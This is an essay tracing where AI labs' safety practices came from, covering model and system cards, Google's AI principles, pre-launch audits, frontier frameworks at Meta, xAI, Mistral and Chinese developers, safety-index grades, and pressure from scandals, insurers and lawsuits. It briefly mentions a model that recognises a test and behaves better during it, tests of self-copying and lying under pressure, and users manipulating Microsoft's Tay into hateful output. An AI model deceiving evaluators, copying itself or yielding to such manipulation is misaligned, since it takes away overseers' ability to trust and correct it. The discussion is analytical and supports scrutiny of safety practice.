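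The researchers tried their questions on product teams at two large technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the questions about law and ethics when they had their own section, so the researchers deleted that section and spread the subject across the others. On a lawyer's advice, they also removed direct questions about whether a team was complying with the law.

Mitchell's team at Google then did the same for trained models. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, including Gebru and Raji, proposed a one- to two-page document for each released model. A model card lists the model's intended uses and the uses its makers rule out, describes the test data, and reports results separately for different groups of people.

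A model card should also report results for combinations of groups, as *Gender Shades* had done. To explain why, Mitchell and colleagues cited a 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The court decided that the company could not have done so because it hired women as secretaries and Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were all white, and the Black factory workers were all men.

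Model cards spread widely, and by 2024 there was a lesson on them for schools. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 model cards and found that having one moderately increased a model's downloads, which gives developers a self-interested reason to write them.

Meta published system cards in February 2022, which covered a whole product and not just the model inside it. OpenAI used the name a year later. The first footnote of the *GPT-4 System Card* acknowledges "inspiration from the concepts of model cards and system cards" and cites both Mitchell's paper and Meta's work. The *GPTV System Card* (2023), on the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, has the same footnote. The link from the ethics researchers to OpenAI's system cards is therefore as well documented as any in the history of these norms.

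OpenAI kept the idea that a developer should publish a model's limits when releasing it. It still covered bias, but mainly through examples, and it did not publish the error rates for each group that were central to the original proposal. It also said almost nothing about the training data. Mitchell and colleagues had allowed for this omission because such details might be impossible to provide, but Gebru's datasheets were designed to provide them.

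The safety and policy staff added most of the rest. The GPT-4 card is about 30 pages long before its references. It compares an early version of the model with the one OpenAI launched to show what the safeguards changed. It also covers help with weapons, ARC's test of whether the model could copy itself, and the risk that releasing GPT-4 would speed up a race between labs. By 2025 Anthropic was publishing system cards of more than a hundred pages, with long sections on the dangers its scaling policy covers and much shorter ones on bias.

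Labs would almost certainly publish some kind of model documentation today if the early safety researchers had never joined them. Ethics researchers had developed the format by 2018, and a group at IBM proposed something similar that year. But without the safety researchers, the documentation would probably cover much less about what a model could do if people misused it or if it acted without human control.

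### A protest at Google

In 2017 Google agreed to help the US Defense Department analyse drone video, in a programme called Project Maven. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest in spring 2018, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and a few days later it published its AI Principles. These listed seven aims and the uses Google ruled out, including weapons and surveillance that breaks international norms.

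The text reflects the concerns of both research communities. One aim was to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, and another was to follow the best practices of AI safety research. But the timing suggests that most of the credit belongs to the protesters, who were mainly ordinary employees. The ethics community had the closer connection to the protest, because Meredith Whittaker, who helped to organise it, had also co-founded a research institute on AI's effects on society. Google had accepted DeepMind's ban on military uses in 2014, but another part of the company still took the contract.

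Other organizations published AI principles before Google did. The Future of Life Institute issued a set of 23 in January 2017, and OpenAI released its Charter two months before Google's list. By 2019 at least 63 initiatives had issued similar statements. Critics found them vague, and companies were not obliged to follow them. In February 2025 Google dropped its list of forbidden uses, including the ban on weapons that its staff had won less than seven years earlier.

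### Checking a product against the principles

Raji and several of Google's ethics researchers, including Mitchell and Gebru, tried to make such principles enforceable inside a company. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, designed an internal audit that a separate team of employees would carry out before a product's launch. It has five stages:

1. **Scoping:** the auditors ask what the product is for and whom it might harm.
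2. **Mapping:** they find out who is building it, and start a list of ways it could fail.
3. **Collecting documents:** they gather the model card, the datasheet and other records, and ask for any that are missing.
4. **Testing:** they try to make the product fail, and rank each risk by how likely and how severe it is.
5. **Reflection:** they compare the results with the company's principles and agree on repairs, or recommend dropping the project.

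Raji and colleagues worked through two invented cases. In one, a seemingly harmless photo booth takes a picture when it detects a smile. The booth may ignore autistic people, or people from cultures where a formal photograph calls for a straight face. The company could train the model on more varied faces and leave the feature off by default. In the other, a tool screens families for child abuse. A false alarm may separate a child from its parents, and a missed case may lead to the child's death, so the audit might end the project.

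Internal audits resemble the scaling policies that followed three years later, since both make a decision about a product depend on tests before its release. The audit already began with a systematic search for possible failures, a step that Siméon Campos found missing from Anthropic's first policy and that Google DeepMind added to its own in 2025. But Raji and colleagues had no equivalent of a capability threshold. They acknowledged that a technical team would want to know how close to equal a product's error rates had to be, and left the answer to future standards.

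Both groups could have arrived at similar procedures by borrowing from the same older industries, so the resemblance doesn't show that the safety researchers copied the audit. Raji and colleagues took the list of possible failures from aerospace engineering and the file of design records from the medical-device industry. Anthropic compared its policy to the testing of cars and aircraft.

Internal auditors can see training data and unfinished models that outsiders can't, but they work for the company they are auditing. Raji and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and warned that audits could turn into "acts of reputation management". By the end of the year, one of the researchers had lost her job after a dispute over what she could publish.

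### Gebru's departure

In autumn 2020 Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of ever larger language models. The paper covered the energy such models use, the prejudice in their training text, and readers' tendency to assume that fluent writing reflects understanding. Google was building such models, and its managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it.

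Gebru replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had objected and why. If the company refused, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, telling colleagues to stop putting effort into diversity programmes that changed nothing. On 2 December Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and that parts of her email to the group were not what it expected from a manager. Gebru said that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

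Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper fell short of the company's standard because it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said the authors had given reviewers one day when they needed two weeks. Gebru's team answered that Google often approved papers at such short notice. More than 2,600 employees signed a letter supporting her, and Sundar Pichai apologised for the distrust the episode caused. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell too, saying she had copied confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

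Neither side disputes that Google's managers could stop Gebru, who co-led the company's ethics team, from publishing a criticism under its name. That matters more for the history of norms than whether she resigned. Dean's complaints about missing references may have been fair, but authors can normally add references in a revision, and Google had asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

Google kept using model cards after Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who had done the most to develop them, had left. Model cards help customers choose a product, which Mitchell and her colleagues had listed among the reasons for companies to adopt them. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which asked whether anyone should build larger models, offered companies no such benefit, and neither did promises to pause development. Mitchell later joined Hugging Face, which publishes a guidebook and a writing tool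 for model cards.

### A list of 21 harms

Google did not manage to bury the argument. The paper came out in March 2021, and that December DeepMind, which belonged to the same parent company, cited it in a catalogue of its own. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, described 21 risks in six areas:

- discrimination and offensive language
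- leaks of private information
- false or misleading information
- deliberate misuse, such as fraud and disinformation
- harm from treating a chatbot as if it were a person
- effects on jobs, inequality and the environment

The researchers marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated", so readers could tell documented harms from forecasts. They left out superintelligence and any danger that depended on abilities several big steps beyond the models of the time.

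This catalogue drew on research in both AI ethics and AI safety, though most of its 21 risks come from the ethics side. Its authors included Sean Legassick, who had helped to lead DeepMind's Ethics & Society unit; Abeba Birhane, a critic of bias in AI datasets; and Geoffrey Irving, one of the early safety researchers.

OpenAI cited DeepMind's catalogue in 2023 when it explained how it had chosen the topics for its expert testers. Of the 12 risk areas in OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, privacy, disinformation, bias and economic effects have close counterparts in the catalogue. Self-replication and power-seeking, which have none, came from the safety researchers, as did most of the dangers in later scaling policies.

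### The quarrel over credit

Some ethics researchers say that safety groups took up their work on audits, documentation and transparency and gave it new names. The complaint is partly about money and attention. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe what they call the distraction argument, the claim that speculative disasters draw talent and funding away from people whom AI is already harming, many of them in marginalised communities. Gebru made a similar case in Wired in 2022. The loss is greater if safety groups also get credit for tools that ethics researchers built.

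Safety researchers answer that they were worried about different dangers and needed different tools. A lab can't learn from a table of error rates by skin type whether its model could help make a weapon or would resist being switched off. Some engineers also find the ethics researchers' advice hard to use, because they can't work out from a call for justice what to change in a model.

The charge of renaming is stronger for some norms than for others. Roytburg and Miller point out that both fields want to see inside opaque models, which ethics researchers call transparency and safety researchers call interpretability. They also pair accountability with scalable oversight. But scalable oversight is about how to supervise a system, while accountability is about who answers for the harm, so someone could solve either problem without solving the other. System cards are a much better example of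 borrowing, which OpenAI acknowledged, though in a footnote that few readers will notice.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) treated fairness and privacy as separate subjects and supported work on them, so it is hard to accuse the early safety researchers of claiming those subjects as their own. The boundary blurred later, when companies began to use "safety" for harms ranging from insults to human extinction.

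### How separate are the two fields?

Roytburg and Miller measured the gap by looking at who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 were purely on safety, 2,959 were purely on ethics, and only 609 (9.5%) covered both.

Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. The figure would be about 50% if the two groups were similar in size and people chose co-authors without regard to field. Chains of co-authors linked 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were randomly shuffled.

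The headline figure of 83.1% probably exaggerates the split. In safety, 73.5% of collaborations stayed inside the field, compared with 68.2% in ethics. These rates imply about 277 safety collaborations and 214 ethics collaborations for every 100 that crossed over, and 491 out of 591 is 83.1%. The calculation therefore seems to include only two kinds of author. But by the study's own count, 51% of the authors in this group had written on both subjects, so they must have been either left out of the calculation or assigned to one side.

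The study's finding about go-betweens is also weaker than it sounds, since a few prolific people connect most research networks. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the fields, but the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels.

Co-authorship can't show who borrowed from whom, because a lab may adopt an idea from people it never writes with, as OpenAI did with model cards. The study also did not count citations or include the labs' own reports, where system cards and scaling policies appear. It does make it less likely that the two fields shared their methods mainly by working together. The written record is better evidence of where the practices discussed here came from.

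| Practice | Ethics source | Safety source | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | Model cards (2018) | Tests for weapons help and self-copying | Strong; OpenAI credits model cards |
| Outside audits | Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) | ARC's test of GPT-4 (2023) | Good that naming companies worked; no sign that ARC copied it |
| Audits before launch | Raji and colleagues (2020) | Scaling policies (2023) | Weak; both borrowed from older industries |
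| Lists of language-model harms | Most of Weidinger and colleagues (2021) | Irving's part in the same paper; later lists of dangerous abilities | Strong; OpenAI cites the paper |
| Company principles | The Maven protest (2018) | Future of Life Institute (2017); OpenAI's Charter (2018) | Strong for the protest's effect on Google; weak for either research field |
| Capability thresholds | None known | Christiano, ARC Evals and Anthropic (2023) | Strong for the safety researchers |

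## What did labs without early safety teams do?

Six developers of large language models began without safety groups like those at DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI: Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. (Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its old name, Zhipu AI.) These six come closest to showing what the industry would have done without the early safety researchers, but the comparison is flawed because they could all read what the other labs published.

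Each date in the table comes from a company's own paper or announcement, so the practice may be older.

| Developer | Started | Staff on advanced-AI safety at the start | Training on human preferences | Red-teaming or similar tests | Model or system cards | Staged release | Scaling policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2013 (AI lab) | None known | July 2023 | 2019 | 2022 | May 2022, to researchers | February 2025 |
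| xAI | 2023 | One outside adviser | November 2023 | By August 2025 | November 2023, very short; August 2025, with safety tests | November 2023, product trial | August 2025 (draft in February) |
| Mistral | 2023 | None known | December 2023 | Unclear | September 2023, very short | December 2023, product trial | None by June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | None known | January 2024 | January 2024 | 2023, mostly technical | None known | None by June 2026 |
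| Alibaba Cloud | 2023 (first chatbot) | None known | September 2023 | July 2024 | 2023, mostly technical | April 2023, invited businesses | None by June 2026 |
| Z.ai | 2019 | None known | March 2023 | June 2024 | 2023, mostly technical | March 2023, invited users | None by June 2026 |

All six labs were training chatbots on people's preferences within fourteen months of ChatGPT's launch, though few companies had used the method before then. Mistral and DeepSeek used the newer version, direct preference optimisation.

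The staged release entries are less impressive than they look. xAI let a limited number of Americans try its chatbot Grok, and Alibaba invited business customers, but software companies normally run trials like these for new products. The trials had little in common with OpenAI's year of misuse studies on GPT-2.

### Meta's first framework

Meta was early with several practices. Its researchers were attacking offensive-language detectors in 2019, and it was publishing system cards by February 2022. But it did not publish a rule for models that might cause a catastrophe until 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) pointed out that publication was not entirely voluntary, since Meta had promised a rule at Seoul.

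Meta (2025) started from disasters it wanted to prevent, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company, whereas earlier scaling policies start from what a model can do. It then identified "threat scenarios" that could lead to each disaster and asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of them. Meta promised to stop development if a model would do so and no safeguard could reduce the risk. If a model gave significant help without making a scenario possible, Meta rated it "high" risk and would not release it until safeguards reduced the risk to moderate.

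Meta argued for this approach on the grounds that the same ability can be useful or dangerous, so a lab that reacts to abilities alone will restrict harmless models. That is a fair point about chemistry, for example. But "uniquely enable" is a demanding test. If a model makes an attack three times cheaper for a group that could have managed it anyway, the attack becomes more likely, but Meta's strictest rule does not apply because the model has not uniquely enabled it.

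Meta's framework also covered only hacking and chemical and biological weapons. Meta had three published examples to work from but left out self-copying and autonomy, the part that came most directly from safety researchers. This is good evidence that a company without such researchers would have thought of weapons and hacking first.

### What Meta changed in 2026

In April 2026 Meta replaced the document with Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

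| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Hacking; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Critical risk | "Stop development" until adequate safeguards exist | "Develop with mitigations", and only while catastrophic risk is acceptable |
| High risk | "Do not release" | Deploy once tested safeguards bring the risk down to moderate |
| Who decides on release | A leadership team | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
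| Main safety publications | Model cards and research papers | A preparedness report for each frontier release, and a description of intended behaviour |

Critics of the change focus on the second row, where an instruction to stop has become an instruction to continue carefully. The substance changed less than the wording. The old rule also let Meta resume once it had found adequate safeguards, and the new one still bars it from continuing to develop a critical model without them. But the old wording made stopping the default, and a manager under pressure would find the new wording easier to accept.

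Other changes made the framework stricter. A model now counts as high risk if it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. Meta's 2025 version excluded disasters that people could already cause with "existing tools and resources", and did not specify whether those tools included other companies' AI models. The new version closes this gap by comparing against a world without general-purpose AI. In 2023, Anthropic had already ruled out comparisons with its rivals' models.

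The section on loss of control covers whether Meta could still evaluate its models before release and monitor them afterwards. One scenario is a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it. Hiring probably contributed to this new interest. In 2025 Meta put Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge of a new lab. The contact for Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) is Nathaniel Li, lead author of WMDP, a widely used test of weapons-related knowledge. But European and Californian rules also covered loss of control by then, and the dates don't show how much each contributed.

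Meta has used the new procedure. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) reported that Muse Spark lacked the autonomy to pose a loss-of-control risk. Three months later, Meta found that Muse Spark 1.1 reached the "high" threshold before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate and released the model. The old framework would probably have allowed the release too, despite its "do not release" label.

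### xAI, whose founder was worried

Musk had warned about AI for a decade when he started xAI in 2023. He recruited from OpenAI, DeepMind and other labs, and took on Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, as an adviser. xAI still was not among the leaders in safety practices, which suggests that a founder's fears are not enough to produce them.

xAI was late in publishing its safety documents. It released a draft framework on the Seoul deadline in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took six. In July it launched Grok 4 without a report on safety testing. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called this irresponsible, and xAI published a model card six weeks later. No law required the card, so the criticism shows that publishing one was a norm.

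The numerical limits in xAI's final framework (2025) were an unusual strength. xAI would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lied in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

Neither limit is strict. A model that lied 49% of the time would pass the second. The first also looks weaker if a user can keep trying. If a model answers 4% of restricted requests and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. Real attempts are not independent. A model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again, but attackers also learn from refusals.

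Still, when a safety policy includes a number, outsiders can catch the company breaking it. About six weeks after xAI's framework came out, Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported that xAI had done so. The article appeared the week California adopted its law requiring large developers to follow their own policies, and it suggested that xAI in particular should take note.

xAI did respond to the law. On 30 December 2025, two days before the act took effect, xAI (2025) updated the framework and stated that it complied. The next version, by xAI (2026), took its list of dangers from the European Code of Practice. Its section on which risks are acceptable contains no numbers, only a promise to proceed when xAI has determined that the risks are acceptable. That is what one would expect from a company that now faces penalties for breaking its own rules, though the European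 code had also given xAI a different structure to follow.

The 2026 version is better in other respects. It requires safety evaluations before public release and allows xAI to reserve some features for trusted users. xAI is also more candid about hacking. In August 2025 it had relied on its models being less capable than a human professional, but ten months later it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help.

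### Grok's record

Most of the harm Grok is known for falls outside these frameworks. In July 2025 it praised Hitler in posts on X, Musk's social network. Around the end of that year, users found that it would undress people in photographs, including children. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade for current harms, citing "mass generation of CSAM" (child sexual abuse material).

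In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations. X then restricted Grok's image feature. The authorities mostly relied on laws about illegal content and online platforms, which had nothing to do with the early safety researchers.

An ordinary red-team exercise should have found this fault before release, since OpenAI's outside testers had already looked for sexual images when they tested DALL-E 2 in 2022. In its August 2025 framework, xAI described Grok's presence on X as an aid to safety because the company could watch public conversations and respond quickly, but in practice this meant that the public discovered the faults.

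xAI maintains on its xAI's *Trust & Safety* page that it actively hires safety researchers. The institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Musk himself seemed unfamiliar with the vocabulary when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him in 2026. "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" he replied, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. (The lawyer meant a system card. xAI publishes its own under the name "model cards".)

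xAI also sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it would expose trade secrets and compel speech (Sokhansanj 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). The law requires roughly the information that Gebru proposed including in datasheets in 2018.

### Mistral and the case for openness

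Two of Mistral's three founders came from Meta and the third from DeepMind, so at least one had worked at a lab with an early safety team. Mistral released its first model as a free download in September 2023 and warned users that it had no moderation mechanisms. The company signed the Seoul commitments the following May, but more than a year after their deadline it had not published a safety framework. It has signed the European code, so the EU's AI Office may have a framework that the public can't see.

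Mistral came last in the institute's index. The company told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose business users can add whatever controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral also thought it was dangerous for "a handful of companies" to decide in private what is safe for everyone.

The point about private decisions is strong, given how often OpenAI and Anthropic have judged their own compliance. The point about controls holds for a bank that wants a careful assistant, but not for a criminal, who can download the same model and leave the controls out. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that found open models behaved worst as autonomous agents, so users who add no controls of their own start with a less safe model.

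### Testing by rule in China

Under Chinese rules that came into force in August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities.

A technical standard from 2024 describes the tests. The developer needs at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including threats to the political system, discrimination and theft of trade secrets. At least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, which happens to match xAI's limit of 1 in 20, and it must refuse no more than 5% of the questions it should answer. The last rule stops a developer from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

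The early safety researchers had no obvious influence on this kind of safety testing, which has firmer pass marks than most Western frameworks. But it mainly covers what a chatbot says to the public. The 31 risks do not include a model that copies itself or escapes human control.

Chinese companies publish some of their testing. In January 2024, DeepSeek described how 20 experts had written 2,400 safety questions for its first large model. In September 2025, eight months after releasing its reasoning model R1, it wrote in the journal *Nature* that R1's built-in safety was moderate, about the same as that of an earlier version of GPT-4o. It also wrote that a separate filtering system made R1 considerably safer, but people who download the model don't get that filter.

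Alibaba has one safety team for its Qwen models and another for the company as a whole, and the institute's reviewers praised it for disclosing signs of misaligned behaviour. They found Z.ai more open than other Chinese developers, and it was the only one to answer the institute's questionnaire. But none of the three had published a scaling policy. The reviewers called it "complete passivity" to leave the most extreme dangers entirely to the government.

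That may be a fair criticism of the companies, but it limits what can be inferred from them about the rest of the industry. A company has less reason to write and publish its own rule where the state decides what is safe enough. Z.ai is a partial exception because it promised at the Seoul summit to publish one.

### What the safety grades measure

The institute's index is the most detailed comparison of these companies. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts assessed the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Each expert gave letter grades in the areas they knew and decided how much each indicator should count. They graded against fixed standards rather than ranking the companies. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the experts' grades within each area, and then averaged the six areas.

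| Company | Overall score | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D− | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

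The three companies with roots in the early safety teams average 2.3, and the other six average about 0.75. The gap is partly a result of the method, because many of the indicators measure whether a company does things that the early safety researchers and their colleagues promoted, such as testing for dangerous abilities and publishing a framework. A high score shows that a company follows those norms, but not that following them makes anybody safer.

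The grades for current harms come closer to measuring results, because they draw on models' performance in safety tests and on known incidents. On these grades, OpenAI and DeepMind are only one step ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral do much worse, so the groups still differ somewhat, but far less clearly than in the grades for frameworks.

The grades also call for caution because the Future of Life Institute can't check what companies tell it, and a company that keeps good practices secret looks the same as one that has none. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer its survey. The institute also belongs to the same circle as the people whose influence is in question. Victoria Krakovna co-founded it before she joined DeepMind's safety team, and Axios noted that several of the experts share the institute's fears about advanced AI. These ties don't make the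 grades wrong, but a panel of AI ethics researchers or security engineers would probably have chosen different indicators.

### Copying, and declining to copy

Even a practice that all nine companies share may have come from a single source. In its 2025 framework, for example, xAI used a flattery test from Anthropic and a method from an OpenAI paper for deciding which instructions a model should obey first. Its WMDP benchmark and its dishonesty test, MASK, came from researchers at the Center for AI Safety, which xAI's adviser runs. The fact that xAI tests for dishonesty is therefore almost no evidence that it would have thought to do so on its own.

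The absence of a practice at a lab is more informative when the lab could have copied it. Adapting a published policy is much easier than inventing one, so a company that didn't adapt one probably wouldn't have invented one. None of the six published a scaling policy in the eight months between Anthropic's first version and the Seoul summit. Meta and xAI wrote theirs after promising to. Mistral and Z.ai made the same promise and had published nothing two years later. By METR's count, 20 companies had signed the Seoul commitments by December 2025 and 12 had published a policy. This strengthens the case that such policies would not have appeared by themselves, and suggests that only some of the companies that promise governments a policy will publish one.

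Another possible explanation is that these labs were behind in capability. A company whose models are a year less capable than the best can wait for others to discover the dangers, so it has less need of rules about them. Meta's history fits this explanation, since its framework became much more detailed in the year it caught up. The six labs may therefore show only how followers behave, and a different leading lab might have felt obliged to write some kind of rule even without safety researchers.

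Founders' attitudes toward AI risk explain less of the difference between labs than one might expect. Musk says AI could kill everyone, and Mark Zuckerberg wants to build it as fast as possible, yet Meta publishes more about its safety testing than xAI does and scores twice as high. Meta, a large public company, already had procedures for reviewing risks before a launch and could fit a new framework into them. Founders' worry seems to matter mainly when it leads them to hire people and give them time, as it did at DeepMind.

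Every lab adopted some version of training from human feedback, basic safety tests and model cards, either because the practice improved the product or because customers or officials expected it. The early safety researchers can therefore take credit for an earlier start and for what their own versions contained, but little for the fact that these practices exist in 2026.

Some practices are rare even at the labs that had early safety teams. The institute's reviewers found that no company had run controlled trials of whether its flagship model helps people do harm, and that almost none had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. Labs with safety researchers also skip most of these practices, so a lack of safety researchers can't be the main reason they are rare. The practices take time or give outsiders some power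 over the company, and safety staff have had trouble getting companies to agree to either.

Agreeing to slow down is the rarest practice, and the one where a single holdout matters most. If five labs out of six test their models for help with weapons, the public gets most of the benefit, but if only five slow down, the sixth takes the lead. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, which one testing firm ranked first on cybersecurity tasks. In an interview about the release, Zuckerberg again rejected a coordinated slowdown (Forlini, 2026, *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*). Meta had not yet announced a decision on whether to let people download the model (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

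## What outside pressure would have produced the same practices?

Labs without early safety teams could copy the labs that had them, so outside pressure is better evidence of what the industry would have done on its own. Scandals, customers, courts and governments all give AI companies reasons to be careful, and most of those reasons would have existed without the early safety researchers.

### What Microsoft learned from Tay

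On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American woman, on Twitter. Tay learned from users' messages and would also repeat what they told it to. Users fed it racist and sexist statements, and it soon praised Hitler. Microsoft took it offline within 16 hours, according to CTech's *Bird's eye view*. Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and said it had stress-tested Tay but had overlooked this kind of coordinated attack.

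That September, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Quartz that AI has to withstand attacks, just as software has to withstand floods of hostile traffic. He was also wondering whether to release a chatbot to the public immediately or to "launch in a different corpus first and watch", meaning to try it on another body of conversation. The second option is close to staged release, and he described it more than two years before OpenAI withheld GPT-2.

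Microsoft also set up Aether, an internal committee on AI ethics. *Aether Committee*, on Eric Horvitz's website, dates it to 2016, while IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* dates it to 2017. Aether soon began reviewing any planned product that might seriously injure someone, damage their legal position or chances in life, or restrict their human rights. Some reviews led Microsoft to reject or limit a customer's project. So several years before the first scaling policy, a company without an early safety team had a procedure that could stop a product. But the reviewers looked at how people would use a product, not at what the underlying model could do, and they judged each case separately instead of setting thresholds in advance.

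It is unclear how much of this was due to Tay. *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023) quotes Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, calling Tay "one of the catalyzing events" for the company's work on the subject. Horvitz's page on the committee, which he co-founded, doesn't mention Tay. He had organised a panel on AI's long-term future in 2008 and 2009, so he might have wanted such a committee even without Tay.

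The lesson spread slowly, even inside Microsoft. Aether could only advise, and Microsoft did not create an office to coordinate its rules until 2019. Four years after Tay, its famous failure had not persuaded most other companies to prepare. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) reported on interviews with 28 organisations, which generally lacked the tools to protect their machine-learning systems from attack.

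Microsoft also didn't learn to wait from its experience with Tay. Scott said the company's work since 2016 had reduced internal resistance to putting OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine. Aether's experts had studied GPT-4 months before its release. But Sarah Bird, who ran engineering for Microsoft's responsible AI work, told CTech that the new Bing "was not fully tested until it reached the users".

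### What buyers and insurers want tested

Business customers don't want an AI product to get them sued. Microsoft promises to defend customers against some copyright claims over what its AI produces, but its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets conditions. Since December 2023, customers who build their own products on its OpenAI service have had to test them for copied material, by red-teaming or an equivalent method, and deal with any significant copying. They also have to provide the test report if they want Microsoft's help with a claim. This gives even a company with no interest in AI safety a good reason to red-team its product, though only for copying.

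Insurance can lead to broader testing. ElevenLabs (2026), which sells AI voice agents for work such as customer support, announced in February that it had become the first company with a new kind of insurance for such agents. To qualify, its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. ElevenLabs wrote that the scenarios were based on "documented real-world AI failures", such as made-up answers.

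This example has ties to safety researchers. The certificate behind the insurance came from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that one of the company's three founders had been an early Anthropic employee, that another had been METR's chief operating officer, and that an Anthropic co-founder had invested. The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) listed protection against catastrophic risks from rogue AI among the company's aims. But the tests ElevenLabs described mostly cover ordinary failures that worry its customers. If people from Anthropic and METR sell that kind of test, insurers without their background are unlikely to demand tests for catastrophe.

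Many insurers may not demand any tests. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to exclude harm caused by generative AI from their liability policies. Nobody yet knew how many would use the exclusions, and some might charge extra to cover the risk instead. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to check how well a company controls it, though the company must then pay for any harm itself.

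### Changes after lawsuits

Several families sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, after children died by suicide or suffered psychological harm. In October 2025 the company announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats. In January 2026 it and Google, which had hired its founders, agreed in principle to settle without admitting liability (Nolan 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The lawsuits were probably a major reason for the ban, but the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating chatbots' effects on children. One critic told Bloomberg Law that the ban left the company's incentives unchanged and that its design could manipulate adults too (*Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*).

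In one of these cases, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the court applied to a chatbot the kind of reasoning that courts use for defective product designs, according to Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026). If other courts agree, any developer that skips an obvious test will find it harder to defend itself.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, made a similar claim against OpenAI on 26 August 2025, alleging defective design and failure to warn (*Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, 2025). The same day, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve (Watwe, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). Two months later, it added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies to the standard tests for its future models (OpenAI, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025).

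OpenAI was already working on better tests for emotional distress when the Raines sued, although the timing makes the lawsuit look like the cause. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) notes that the original card, published before the lawsuit, had mentioned this work. The lawsuit may have sped it up. OpenAI already had staff who tested models before release, and a company without them would probably have taken longer to respond.

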